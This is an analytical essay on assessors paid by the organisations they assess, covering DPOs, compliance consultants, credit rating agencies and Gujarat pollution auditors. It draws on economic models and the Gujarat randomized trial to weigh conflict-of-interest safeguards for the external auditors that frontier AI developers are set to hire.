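# Auditors paid by the companies they check: evidence on conflict-of-interest safeguards and its use for AI auditing

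## How assessors come to be paid by those they assess

In an auditee-pays arrangement, an organisation chooses and pays the outside person or firm that judges it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are about to enter such arrangements on a larger scale. Six technology companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, have agreed with the White House to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They now have to decide whom to hire and on what terms, and whether anyone outside the company will have reason to believe an auditor that lives on its fees. The White House accord gives them little to go on. It contains no definition of independence and no rule on conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out.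 (Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she stands to gain from stricter rules on who may do the work.)

Auditees in other trades have paid their assessors for decades. An assessor is any outside person or firm that judges an organisation's compliance, creditworthiness or safety, and the auditee is the organisation it judges.

An assessor needs access to documents, staff and systems that only the auditee can give, so the two need some kind of agreement whoever pays. The auditee also has a reason to pay, because it gains when outsiders trust it. A borrower with a good rating pays less interest, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer that passes an audit may find it easier to win government contracts. The people who read the findings are many and scattered, and each would rather someone else paid for the report. Credit rating agencies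 ran into this problem. For decades they sold their ratings to investors by subscription, but in the early 1970s the large American agencies began to charge bond issuers instead. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it too easy for investors to share the rating books. Legislators also have a reason to favour the arrangement, since a law that makes companies hire assessors adds very little to public spending.

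### What each assessor does

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer (DPO), along with companies whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data. The DPO advises the organisation on its data protection duties, monitors whether it meets them, and is the contact point for the data protection authority and for the people whose data the organisation holds. An outsourced DPO does this work under a service contract. The organisation chooses and pays the DPO, but it may not tell the DPO how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing it.

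The contract can still let the client put pressure on the DPO. A guide to DPO contracts from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy staff, recommends a fixed term, and the GDPR's ban on dismissal does not mention renewal. A DPO whose contract is not renewed could argue that this was a penalty, but would have to show the client's motive. The guide leaves open whether a DPO may accept a client's offer to pay partly in company stock. It also advises DPO firms to have the client indemnify them against third-party lawsuits, so the DPO relies on the client for protection against the people most likely to complain.

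Compliance consultants help companies follow the law by writing policies, training staff and running practice inspections. The client picks them, pays them and can end the contract. Some consultants also serve as the client's chief compliance officer. American securities rules require investment advisers and funds to designate such an officer to administer the firm's compliance policies, and some firms give the post to an unaffiliated third party, as Regulation Tomorrow's *OCIE releases risk alert on investment advisers and funds* (2015) describes. The firm remains "accountable for its own deficiencies", according to an alert from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, that InvestmentNews' *SEC warns advisers about outsourcing compliance* (2015) quotes. A fund's board, including a majority of its independent directors, must approve the officer's appointment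 and pay, and only the board can remove the officer. By contrast, the rule for investment advisers has no such clause, so an adviser can drop an outsourced officer as it would any other supplier.

A compliance consultant is different from an independent compliance monitor, an outsider who checks whether a company is meeting its obligations, often under a settlement with an enforcement agency. Even under such a settlement, the company itself may appoint the monitor, according to Governance Authority's glossary entry *Independent Compliance Monitor*.

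A credit rating agency publishes opinions, usually as letter grades, on how likely a borrower or a security is to default. The issuer, meaning the company, bank or government that sells the debt, usually requests the rating, pays for it and supplies confidential information. This form of the auditee-pays arrangement is called issuer-pays. Investors rely on the grades, as do regulators whose rules refer to ratings. An issuer unhappy with its rating can take its next bond to another agency, though the first agency may continue to rate the issuer without a fee. An issuer can also ask several agencies for a preliminary view and pay only for the most favourable rating. This practice is known as shopping, and other kinds of auditee can do it too.

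An AI auditor is an outside party that tests a frontier developer's models or checks its safety practices and claims. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that test AI models, want these audits to rest on deep access to non-public information, and expect users, investors, insurers and policymakers to rely on the results. For now, developers that grant this access do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the findings. Laws are only beginning to regulate this relationship. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to retain an independent auditor every year. Developers may pay the auditor as long as the payment does not depend on the results.

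The four arrangements look much alike until one asks who can end them.

| Assessor | Task | Who appoints and pays it | Who relies on its work | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced DPO | Advises on data protection and monitors it | The organisation that holds the data | The organisation, the data protection authority, people whose data it holds | The organisation, but not for doing the job |
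| Compliance consultant | Helps a firm follow the law; may serve as its chief compliance officer | The client; a fund's board must approve its chief compliance officer | The client first, regulators and investors indirectly | The client; for a fund's chief compliance officer, only the board |
| Credit rating agency | Publishes opinions on the risk of default | Usually the issuer of the debt | Investors, lenders, regulators | The issuer can end the contract, but the agency may keep rating it unpaid |
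| AI auditor | Tests models, checks safety practices and claims | The developer | Users, investors, insurers, policymakers | The developer, within the limits of its contract |

### Advising and vouching

Some of this work is advice to the auditee, and some of it is a judgement that outsiders use. An adviser should be loyal to the client. A consultant who finds a gap in a firm's records should tell the firm, help to close the gap, and in most cases keep it confidential. The same loyalty in a rating agency would defeat the purpose of the rating, because investors rely on it instead of reading the borrower's books. If an assessment is too favourable, it harms people who never saw the evidence, whereas overly favourable advice first harms the client, who has at least some chance of noticing.

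A single firm can provide both advice and assurance, and one can easily become the other. A consultant's report on a client's controls is advice while the client keeps it private, but becomes assurance once the client shows it to a regulator or customer. Desai gives the example of a firm that helped design an AI developer's controls and then vouches for its own advice by evaluating them.

The GDPR makes the data protection officer (DPO) both an adviser to the organisation and a monitor of it, with a duty to cooperate with the authority that can fine it. A DPO issues no public certificate, but regulators and customers still get some assurance from knowing that a company has one, because they will reasonably suppose that somebody with a degree of independence is watching. The extra tasks that the IAPP guide lists for outsourced DPOs mix the two roles further. They include an inventory of the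 client's data processing, an assessment of risky new projects and a baseline compliance audit, and the person who sells these may go on to monitor the resulting programme. The GDPR allows a DPO to take on other tasks only if they create no conflict of interest, which leaves much room for dispute over which tasks are allowed.

AI auditors, too, will probably advise developers as well as vouch for them. Brundage and colleagues hope that auditors who work with several developers will carry good safety practices from one to the next, which would be a useful form of advice.

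### Capture, independence and the routes to bias

An assessor is captured when it serves the interests of the company it assesses instead of those of the people who rely on its findings. This can happen without a bribe or a false statement. For example, an evaluator can agree to a narrow scope, test honestly within it and issue a favourable report, which customers then read as an endorsement of the whole system.

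Independence is supposed to prevent this, and it has two senses. Independence in fact is actual freedom from influence, while independence in appearance is what an informed outsider would believe about it. The SEC's rule for the auditors of listed companies covers both: an accountant fails it if they are incapable of impartial judgement, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they are. An assessor can have one kind of independence without the other. A DPO who holds a block of the client's shares may give scrupulous advice that nobody has reason to trust, and an auditor with spotless disclosures may privately hope for a job at the auditee. Appearance is easier to regulate because fees and shareholdings, unlike states of mind, leave a record. Governance Authority's *Independence and Objectivity* sets out a related distinction used by internal auditors,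 in which independence concerns reporting lines and position in the organisation, and objectivity is an individual's state of mind.

Influence can reach a judgement by four routes, and closing one leaves the others open.

The most obvious pressure on an assessor is the fear of losing the client. Its strength depends on how much of the assessor's income comes from that client and how easily the client could find a more agreeable assessor. AI auditors are vulnerable to this pressure because they have few potential clients. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so an auditor that offends one of them puts a sixth of those potential clients at risk. Even an unpaid evaluator can face similar pressure if it depends on a developer for access to unreleased models, because it could lose that access.

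Even when an organisation can't dismiss its assessor, the assessor has a reason to avoid annoying the people who award contracts there if it hopes to sell them more work. The assessment itself may bring in little income or lose money, with the profit coming from side services, meaning consulting or other work that the assessor sells to the organisation it assesses.

The hope of a job with the auditee influences individual assessors, and may run against the interests of their own firm. An analyst who wants such a job gains if the auditee sees them as reasonable, but a lenient finding may later embarrass the analyst's employer. A firm with sound incentives could therefore still produce biased findings.

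Unlike the other routes, unconscious bias towards the client leaves the assessor believing everything in the report. Much of the evidence in an assessment is ambiguous, and an assessor who has spent weeks with the client's staff, heard their explanations first and knows who is paying may resolve doubtful points in the client's favour without noticing. Penalties for dishonesty do little to prevent this, because the assessor is not being dishonest. This route is also the hardest to observe from outside, because the result can look the same as an honest difference of opinion.

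### The safeguards and the test they have to pass

Lawmakers, regulators and researchers have tried or proposed a good many remedies. Nine of them recur:

- Outside appointment: a regulator or other third party chooses the assessor.
- Central payment pool: a fund pays assessors at set rates, so that no auditee pays its own.
- Back-checks: a second party repeats part of an assessment to test the first assessor's accuracy.
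- Rotation: the assessor, or its lead person, must change after a set period.
- Bans on side services: the assessor may not sell other work to the auditee.
- Cooling-off periods: the assessor's staff must wait before taking a job with the auditee, or the reverse.
- Disclosure: the assessor reveals its fees, commercial ties and conflicts of interest.
- Liability: those whom a careless or dishonest finding harms can sue the assessor.
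- Public inspection of assessors: a public body examines their work and can punish them for it.

Several of these safeguards already appear in plans for AI. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods in both directions, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

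Most of the nine safeguards address only part of the problem. A cooling-off period addresses an assessor's hope of a job with the client, but not the fee the client pays. Rotation limits how much future income an assessor can expect from one client, but an assessor in their last year may still want a consulting contract afterwards. Back-checks, unusually, don't depend on knowing the motive, because a second measurement can expose unconscious errors as well as deliberate ones. Reformers can also combine safeguards, as researchers did in a trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, and the combination may achieve what no single rule would.

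A safeguard has worked only if it made findings more accurate or auditees behave better. Compliance with a rule is easier to count, but it doesn't show either improvement. Every company in a country could change its lead auditor on schedule while the audits stayed as lenient as before. A rule that makes audits look better without improving them can even do harm, because it encourages outsiders to rely more on the findings.

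Tougher findings are not sufficient evidence either. An assessor that fears lawsuits can protect itself by marking everybody down, and an investor who acts on a needlessly gloomy rating is also misinformed. A fair test therefore needs a measure of the truth that does not come from the assessor. For credit ratings, this can be whether the borrower later defaulted, and for a factory's emissions, a second reading at the same chimney. Data protection has fewer such measures because many breaches never become known. In AI safety, a second team can re-run a test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack, if the developer gives the team access. A developer's claim that its controls would prevent a rare catastrophe is much harder to check, because years would probably pass without one even if the controls were bad.

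## Economic models of why a paid assessor shades its findings

An assessor has little to fear from a false finding if the truth seldom comes out. Most economic models of paid assessors build on this point, and they reduce to a comparison known here as the deterrence condition. Suppose an assessor has reached an unwelcome conclusion about a client. If it reports the conclusion, the client may leave and take its future business elsewhere. If it shades the finding, it keeps the client but risks a loss should the truth emerge later. The assessor gains by shading when

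value of keeping the client > chance of exposure × loss after exposure.

The value of the client is the profit it brings, not the revenue, because staff who stop serving one client can serve another. The chance of exposure is usually smaller than it looks, because the hidden problem must cause visible harm, somebody must trace that harm to the assessment, and they must then show that the assessor knew. If each step has a one-in-three chance, the chance of exposure is one in 27. The loss from exposure can include fines and damages, but in most of the models it is future business from other clients.

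The condition applies only to shading that is a deliberate choice, so it leaves out unconscious bias, which the next section covers through laboratory experiments.

### One large client or many small ones

Competition should push audit fees down to cost, which would leave auditors no financial reason to lie to keep a client. DeAngelo (1981) explained how auditors can still profit from keeping a client in *Auditor size and audit quality* and a companion paper of the same year. Simunic and Stein (1986) set out her argument step by step in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor's first year with a client costs more than later years because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Rival bidders know that the winner can earn this cost back later, so they offer a first-year fee below cost, a practice called low-balling.

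Suppose that the first audit of a company costs $124,000 and each later one $80,000. With interest at 10%, competition pushes the annual fee down to $84,000. The auditor that wins the client loses $40,000 in the first year and then makes $4,000 a year for as long as it keeps the client. Those later profits are worth $40,000 today, so the auditor only breaks even overall. But after the first year, it would lose the remaining profits (which economists call a client-specific quasi-rent) if the client left, and this gives the client bargaining power.

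An auditor's other clients give it a reason to report honestly, since they may leave if they learn that it lied. DeAngelo compared the auditor's future profits from these clients to a bond that it forfeits if it cheats, and concluded that larger firms should be more independent because they have more to lose.

In an example with invented numbers, two firms audit a company, X, and each expects $500,000 in future profit from it. The small firm has five other clients worth $40,000 each, and the large firm has 200 such clients. X will leave unless it gets a clean report that it doesn't deserve. If the truth comes out, the auditor loses every client including X, which would cost the small firm $700,000 and the large one $8.5 million. With a 10% chance of exposure, the small firm expects to lose $70,000 by lying, which is less than the $500,000 it would lose if X left, so it lies. The large firm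 expects to lose $850,000 by lying, so it reports honestly. The chance of exposure would have to be above about 71% to keep the small firm honest, but only above about 6% for the large firm.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that every client leaves. If only a fifth of the large firm's other clients left, exposure would cost it $2.1 million. At a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost would be $210,000, and the large firm too would gain by lying. Also, a partner at the large firm who earns most of their income from X is in much the same position as the small firm, however many clients their colleagues have.

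Simunic and Stein also objected that the argument depends on auditors facing a significant learning curve, which nobody had yet shown. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. The bond gives an auditor a reason to report what it has found, but Simunic and Stein thought the bond's connection with discovery was very vague.

Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, emphasizes how widely a firm spreads its fee income, which seems the better way to state the result. Even a huge firm that gets half its profit from one client has little other business to lose compared with what it gains by pleasing that client. The same arithmetic is discouraging for AI auditors. An auditor with equally valuable contracts at all six companies that signed the White House accord would need a chance of exposure above one in six to stay honest, and an auditor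 with a single client would have no other business at risk.

### Trusting investors and competing agencies

Company auditors collect their fee whatever their opinion, but a credit rating agency traditionally collected one only if the issuer chose to publish the rating, so a harsh rating cost the agency money immediately. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models this payment arrangement.

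In their model, half of all investments are good and never default, and the other half sometimes default. An agency announces its fee, runs an imperfect test and proposes a rating, which the issuer then buys or refuses. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, while trusting investors believe any published rating. Investors may be trusting because they have little reason to check, like a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on the fund's returns.

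No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only from good ones. It loses its future profits if it gives a good rating against its own test result and the investment then defaults. Suppose the test is right 90% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time. An investment that tests bad then has an 18% chance of defaulting, so the agency would turn down a $1 million fee only if its future profits were worth more than about $5.6 million.

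Only trusting investors pay more for an investment with an inflated rating, so the more of them there are, the higher the fee an issuer will pay and the more likely the agency is to inflate. Agencies are also more likely to inflate in booms, because investors check less and fewer defaults occur to expose a false rating. Issuers that bring a lot of business get more generous treatment. A more accurate test can make inflation more or less likely, since it makes a good rating more valuable to investors who believe it but also makes a false rating more likely to end in default. The market is worse off with an agency that always inflates than with no agency.

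In Bolton and colleagues' model, competition between rating agencies has opposing effects on the incentive to inflate ratings. It reduces the fee each agency can charge for an inflated rating, because a second good rating adds less than the first, but it also leaves each agency with less future business to lose by inflating. They also prove that even when agencies tell the truth, the market as a whole does worse with two of them than with one.

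Suppose each agency's test is right 80% of the time. A single honest agency will give a good rating to 20% of bad investments. With two honest agencies whose errors are independent, 36% of bad investments get at least one good rating, which the issuer can publish without buying the other. Good investments also benefit, because their chance of at least one good rating rises from 80% to 96%. But issuers can now more often set a high price that only trusting investors will pay, and investors lose the information in the unpublished rating.

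This argument against competition applies only when issuers can shop for ratings and a fair number of investors trust those ratings. Two truthful agencies still produce better outcomes than one that inflates. In the same model, requiring issuers to buy ratings from both agencies would eliminate the problem, because neither agency could lose its fee by being honest and investors would see both ratings.

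### When reputation fails to keep an agency honest

Bolton and colleagues mostly treat reputation as a fixed sum that an agency can lose. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, instead let it rise and fall with the agency's record. They find that concern for reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency sometimes rates too laxly, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings.

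A better reputation can lead to worse ratings. Investors rely most on agencies they trust, so an inflated rating from a trusted agency is worth the most to an issuer. An agency can therefore spend years building a good name through honest work and then profit from it by selling inflated ratings. Bolton and colleagues describe this pattern as a reputation cycle.

Another reason is that a single failure does the least harm to the agency with the best reputation, because investors can reasonably put it down to bad luck. Suppose that investors are 99% sure an agency is honest, and that highly rated bonds default 2% of the time if it is honest and 10% of the time if it is lax. After one default, they should still be 95% sure. If they had started out only 60% sure, the same default would have cut their confidence to 23%.

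Future profits also have to matter enough to keep an agency honest. Bolton and colleagues add a second and final period to their model, in which an agency has no later profits to lose and always inflates its ratings. In the first period, it compares the profit from inflating now with the chance of losing the same profit later. With the 18% chance of default used above, it stays honest only if later profits count for more than 5.6 times as much as present ones. That may be true at the start of a boom, when years of growing business lie ahead, but is much less likely near its end. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, likewise makes the value of reputation vary with economic conditions, including fees, default rates and competition for analysts in the labour market.

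### Shopping among honest assessors

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp showed this in 2009 with a model in which agencies make unbiased forecasts of an asset's value and issuers choose which forecasts to publish.

Suppose two agencies rate the same bond, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The issuer publishes the higher rating. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Since the average error is zero, the average bias is half the average gap. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √2 and an average size of 2/√π, or about 1.128, so the published rating is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high.

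For larger numbers of ratings, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the average distance between the highest and lowest values. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the highest value is on average half that distance above the mean. For three ratings, the distance is 1.693, so the bias is 0.85.

The bias is proportional to the size of the errors, which is why Skreta and Veldkamp emphasize complexity. The table applies the calculation to two invented bonds that both deserve a score of 70. Agencies' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points for the simple bond and 12 for the complex one.

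| Ratings the issuer obtains | Bias in standard deviations | Average published score, simple bond | Average published score, complex bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.3 | 76.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 73.4 | 80.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 74.7 | 84.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 76.2 | 88.5 |

For most of the time issuers had been paying for ratings, upgrades outnumbered downgrades. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that the incentive to shop for ratings could have little effect while assets were simple, because agencies largely agreed, and that it became important once issuers began selling products that agencies found hard to value.

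The figures in the table assume independent errors. Agencies that use similar data and methods tend to make the same mistakes, so issuers gain less from shopping. If the correlation between two agencies' errors is 0.75, the bias of 0.56 falls by half. The models also assume that some buyers don't correct for the bias. An investor who knew that an issuer had obtained three ratings could subtract 0.85 standard deviations and recover an unbiased estimate, but investors often lack that information. Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, said in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on", and that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

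Penalties for lying can't stop this kind of inflation, because nobody has lied.

### What each safeguard should do

Outside appointment and a central payment pool both reduce the value of keeping the client. If the auditee has no say in who assesses it next year, the assessor won't lose future assessments by reporting a harsh finding. Either arrangement also stops the auditee from shopping for a favorable assessment, if it gets only one and can't suppress it. Mathis and colleagues propose a similar "platform-pays" model, in which issuers pay a central platform that picks the rating agency. Under all of these arrangements, the auditee can still offer the assessor other rewards, such as consulting contracts or jobs.

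Flat rates may also weaken the incentive to work hard. Bolton and colleagues found this problem in a milder reform, a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three largest rating agencies. It required issuers to pay up front for an agency's initial analysis, whatever the rating. In their model, this removes the reason to inflate ratings. But an agency that has already been paid, and whose care nobody can observe, will do as little as possible, and its rating becomes no better than a coin toss. Issuers foresee this and stop hiring agencies. Bolton and colleagues therefore want a regulator to oversee the agencies' methods. A payment pool with flat rates would need something similar, perhaps a rule that gives more work to assessors whose findings hold up.

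A ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in the Illinois law on AI developers, covers only the current fee. The auditee can still replace the assessor next time. It can also commission several assessments and publish only the most favorable, unless it has to disclose them all. In Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, combining up-front fees with automatic disclosure of all ratings gives the best possible outcome, as long as agencies maintain the quality of their work. Even then, an issuer may learn informally what an agency is likely to say before commissioning a rating.

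Rotation does less than one might expect because it reduces both the profit from keeping a client and the profit an auditor risks losing from its other clients. Suppose a rule halves the future profit an auditor can expect from every client. For the large firm in the earlier example, X is now worth $250,000, but its other clients are worth $4 million instead of $8 million. The firm still needs to face about a 6% chance of exposure to stay honest. Rotation should help more in an auditor's last year with a client, when it has no future audit fees to protect. It should also help through the successor, who will go over the same books and has no reason to hide a predecessor's mistakes.

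Banning side services makes a client worth less to the firm that assesses it. If $300,000 of X's value to the small firm came from consulting, a ban would lower the chance of exposure needed to deter the firm from lying from 71% to 50%, though the firm would probably still lie. A cooling-off period affects the individual analyst, who is deterred only if the expected loss from exposure outweighs the prospect of a future salary at the client.

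Back-checks and public inspection raise the chance of exposure. If a second party repeats a random tenth of all audits and always finds the truth, that chance is at least 10%, which is enough to keep the large firm honest but far too low for the small one. To keep the small firm honest at that rate, a regulator would have to add a fine of more than $4.3 million, about six times what all its clients are worth to it. Inspectors who read only the assessor's files will catch less shading than a second measurement would, because the files can look in order even when a judgement was shaded.

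Legal liability increases what an assessor loses if it is caught lying, so a large enough penalty could in principle deter lying even when the chance of being caught is small. But a penalty larger than the assessor can pay adds no further deterrence. If the chance of being caught is 1%, deterring a firm that gains $500,000 by lying requires a loss above $50 million, which the firm may not be able to pay. Courts may also decline to impose the penalty. When Bolton and colleagues wrote, American rating agencies had won most of the cases against them, partly by arguing that ratings were free speech.

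Disclosing fees and conflicts helps readers who adjust for what they learn. *Seller paid Ratings* (2022) suggests that rating agencies should have to disclose their fees, much as underwriters, the banks that sell new securities, must print their commissions in the prospectus. Sophisticated investors could use this information, but they already expect ratings to be somewhat inflated. The trusting investors who create the problem in Bolton and colleagues' model by definition won't use it.

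Safeguards that rely on exposure fail when the quality of an audit is rarely revealed. Suppose an AI auditor gains $500,000 by wrongly approving controls against a catastrophe, and the chance that anyone finds out is one in a thousand. To deter this, the auditor would have to stand to lose at least $500 million if exposed. Even a disaster may not show whether the auditor lied. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell after a default whether an agency was dishonest or unlucky, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". In the models, measures that reduce the value of keeping the client work better when exposure is unlikely, because they work whether or not the truth emerges.

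### Whether reputation is enough, and who else could pay

Rating agencies have long replied that their business depends on their reputation. An issuer pays for a rating because investors believe it, so an agency that loses their trust should lose its customers too. Cole and Cooley model this defence formally in *Rating Agencies*, and in their model reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments even though issuers pay. They accept that some distortion remains because issuers need not reveal the ratings they buy, but they put more of the blame on regulators who rely on ratings. That fits the deterrence condition, because if the law makes banks and funds hold highly rated bonds, issuers will need ratings even from an agency that investors distrust, and the agency has less to lose from damaging its reputation.

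The rating agencies had profits to protect. Moody's operating margin was above 50% for six years running before the financial crisis. Exposure can also destroy an assessor, as it did the audit firm Arthur Andersen after its client Enron collapsed. But DeAngelo's argument implies that Andersen, as one of the largest audit firms in the world, had a great deal to lose, and it still approved Enron's accounts.

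The defence is most convincing for ordinary company bonds, where defaults are public and agencies have long records that investors can compare. It is weak for new and complicated products, which have no such record and may bring in a lot of money before one exists. A later section looks at records of past ratings, which offer a way to test this.

If reputation isn't enough, somebody other than the auditee could pay, but other payers also have interests in the result. An investor who owns a bond doesn't want it downgraded, while one who is betting against it does. A fund manager who is allowed to buy only highly rated bonds can gain from inflated ratings, because inflation lets the fund hold riskier bonds that pay more interest. A rating agency that depends on a few large subscribers has the same reason to please them as it would have to please issuers.

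Governments borrow money, so a government-funded rating agency would have to rate its own funder. A ministry may also want to avoid a panic or protect an industry it has promoted. If it appoints the auditors of AI developers while trying to attract investment from those developers, an auditor who hopes for another appointment has reason to avoid an embarrassing report.

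## Experiments that changed who chose and paid the assessor

Since 1996, industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to file an environmental audit every year. Under the original rules, each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the smoke and waste water, and sent the readings to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. In 2009 and 2010, a team of economists worked with the board to change this arrangement for about half the plants in two regions. Auditors for those plants were appointed by an outside party, paid from a central pool and subject to back-checks. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

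### A market in compliant readings

Under Gujarat's old rules, which looked strict on paper, the board recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. The rules already required rotation, since no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Audit prices showed that this achieved little. Plants and auditors told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that stayed under the old rules later reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. But the sampling and laboratory work for a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely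 reviewed them, so under the deterrence condition auditors had little reason to be honest.

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists chose 233 of them at random for the new scheme, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new scheme had four parts:

- The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
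- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this class, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

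Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants that were still under the old rules. Nobody had told those plants' auditors to expect this, and the board never saw the results.

When auditors in Gujarat invented readings, they most often chose numbers just below the legal limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors hired by the plants reported 93% of plants as compliant and placed 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. Back-checks by the colleges found only 19% of the same plants in that band and 59% above the limit. If plants had been adjusting their equipment to comply as cheaply as possible, or if officials had set the limit to suit what plants already emitted, the back-checks would have bunched there too. The results therefore rule out both of these innocent explanations.

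| | Plant hired and paid the auditor | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks placed just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as compliant | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

The 29% is a share of readings, not of plants, since auditors measured several pollutants at each plant. It is the difference between the 84.5% of readings that auditors reported as compliant and the 55.7% that the colleges found compliant. The true figure for the old system may have been higher, because the economists gave priority to back-checking old-system plants whose auditors also worked in the new scheme, and these auditors had some experience of being checked.

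Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. They reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants the economists had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from attracting more honest auditors or making audit firms richer, since either change would have affected a firm's reports on all its clients.

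### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured emissions at 408 plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme than at the others. Most of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while air pollution hardly differed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the overall estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, since the plants had long records of violations.

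The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The cuts came from the dirtiest plants, many of which were still far over the limit afterwards. Among plants whose waste water received no further treatment, one measure of organic waste in the water averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations on this measure would be about 61 milligrams per litre, which would still leave an average plant in violation.

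The dirtiest plants also had the most to lose from an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit.

Some plants still avoided audits entirely under the new scheme. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants in it filed no report, much the same as before the trial. The economists also found signs that especially dirty plants under the old rules were avoiding audits.

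### Which part of the scheme did the work

The trial was too small to test the four parts separately, and three of them began on the same day. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor gains business from a reputation for leniency, even with some risk of a back-check. An auditor who is assigned but still paid the old fee can't afford to take the samples. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money, or hand some of it back to the plant, and go on inventing numbers.

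The accuracy bonus began after the first year, later than the scheme's other changes. Auditors in the new scheme already reported more pollution than auditors elsewhere in that first year, so part of the improvement did not depend on the bonus. Their readings then drifted down, probably because plants were becoming cleaner, but rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while readings at the other plants showed no such jump. This is good evidence that the bonus helped, but it is weaker than a randomised comparison because something else may have changed for the same auditors at the same time. For example, the economists showed each auditor how the bonus formula worked by applying it to their first-year readings, and auditors who learned how inaccurate they had been might have improved even without a bonus.

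Back-checks may also have helped on their own. When the colleges began to check plants still under the old rules, audit firms that had recently had a client checked became more accurate at those plants, apparently because they realised that any plant could be checked. There is no similar evidence on the separate effects of random assignment or the central pool, so a government that adopted only the pool could not cite Gujarat as evidence that it would work.

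The same team ran a second trial in which retired board staff roughly doubled government inspections at some plants, from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report to one of its funders, gives preliminary results. The board cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The team attributes this to the several steps that still separate an inspection from a penalty. Both trials measured pollution too imprecisely to prove that better audits reduce it more than extra inspections do, but extra inspections were clearly not an easy substitute for better audits.

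The economists estimated that the new audit scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They recommended that the board assign auditors at random, fix their pay and hire outside experts for back-checks. The board appears to have written random assignment into its rules in 2015. The rule change alone would not show that the improvement lasted, since the old rules had also seemed sound on paper. The trial ran for only two years on research funding, and a permanent pool would need a levy or a budget. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. As far as they knew when they published, auditees in every other market hired their auditors directly.

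### Letting investors choose

Reformers could let the people who rely on an audit choose the auditor, rather than taking the choice away from everyone with a stake in the result. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, tested this in a laboratory market. They varied who could hire and fire the auditor and counted independence violations directly, which nobody can do with real audits. Auditors committed fewer violations when investors held this power than when managers did.

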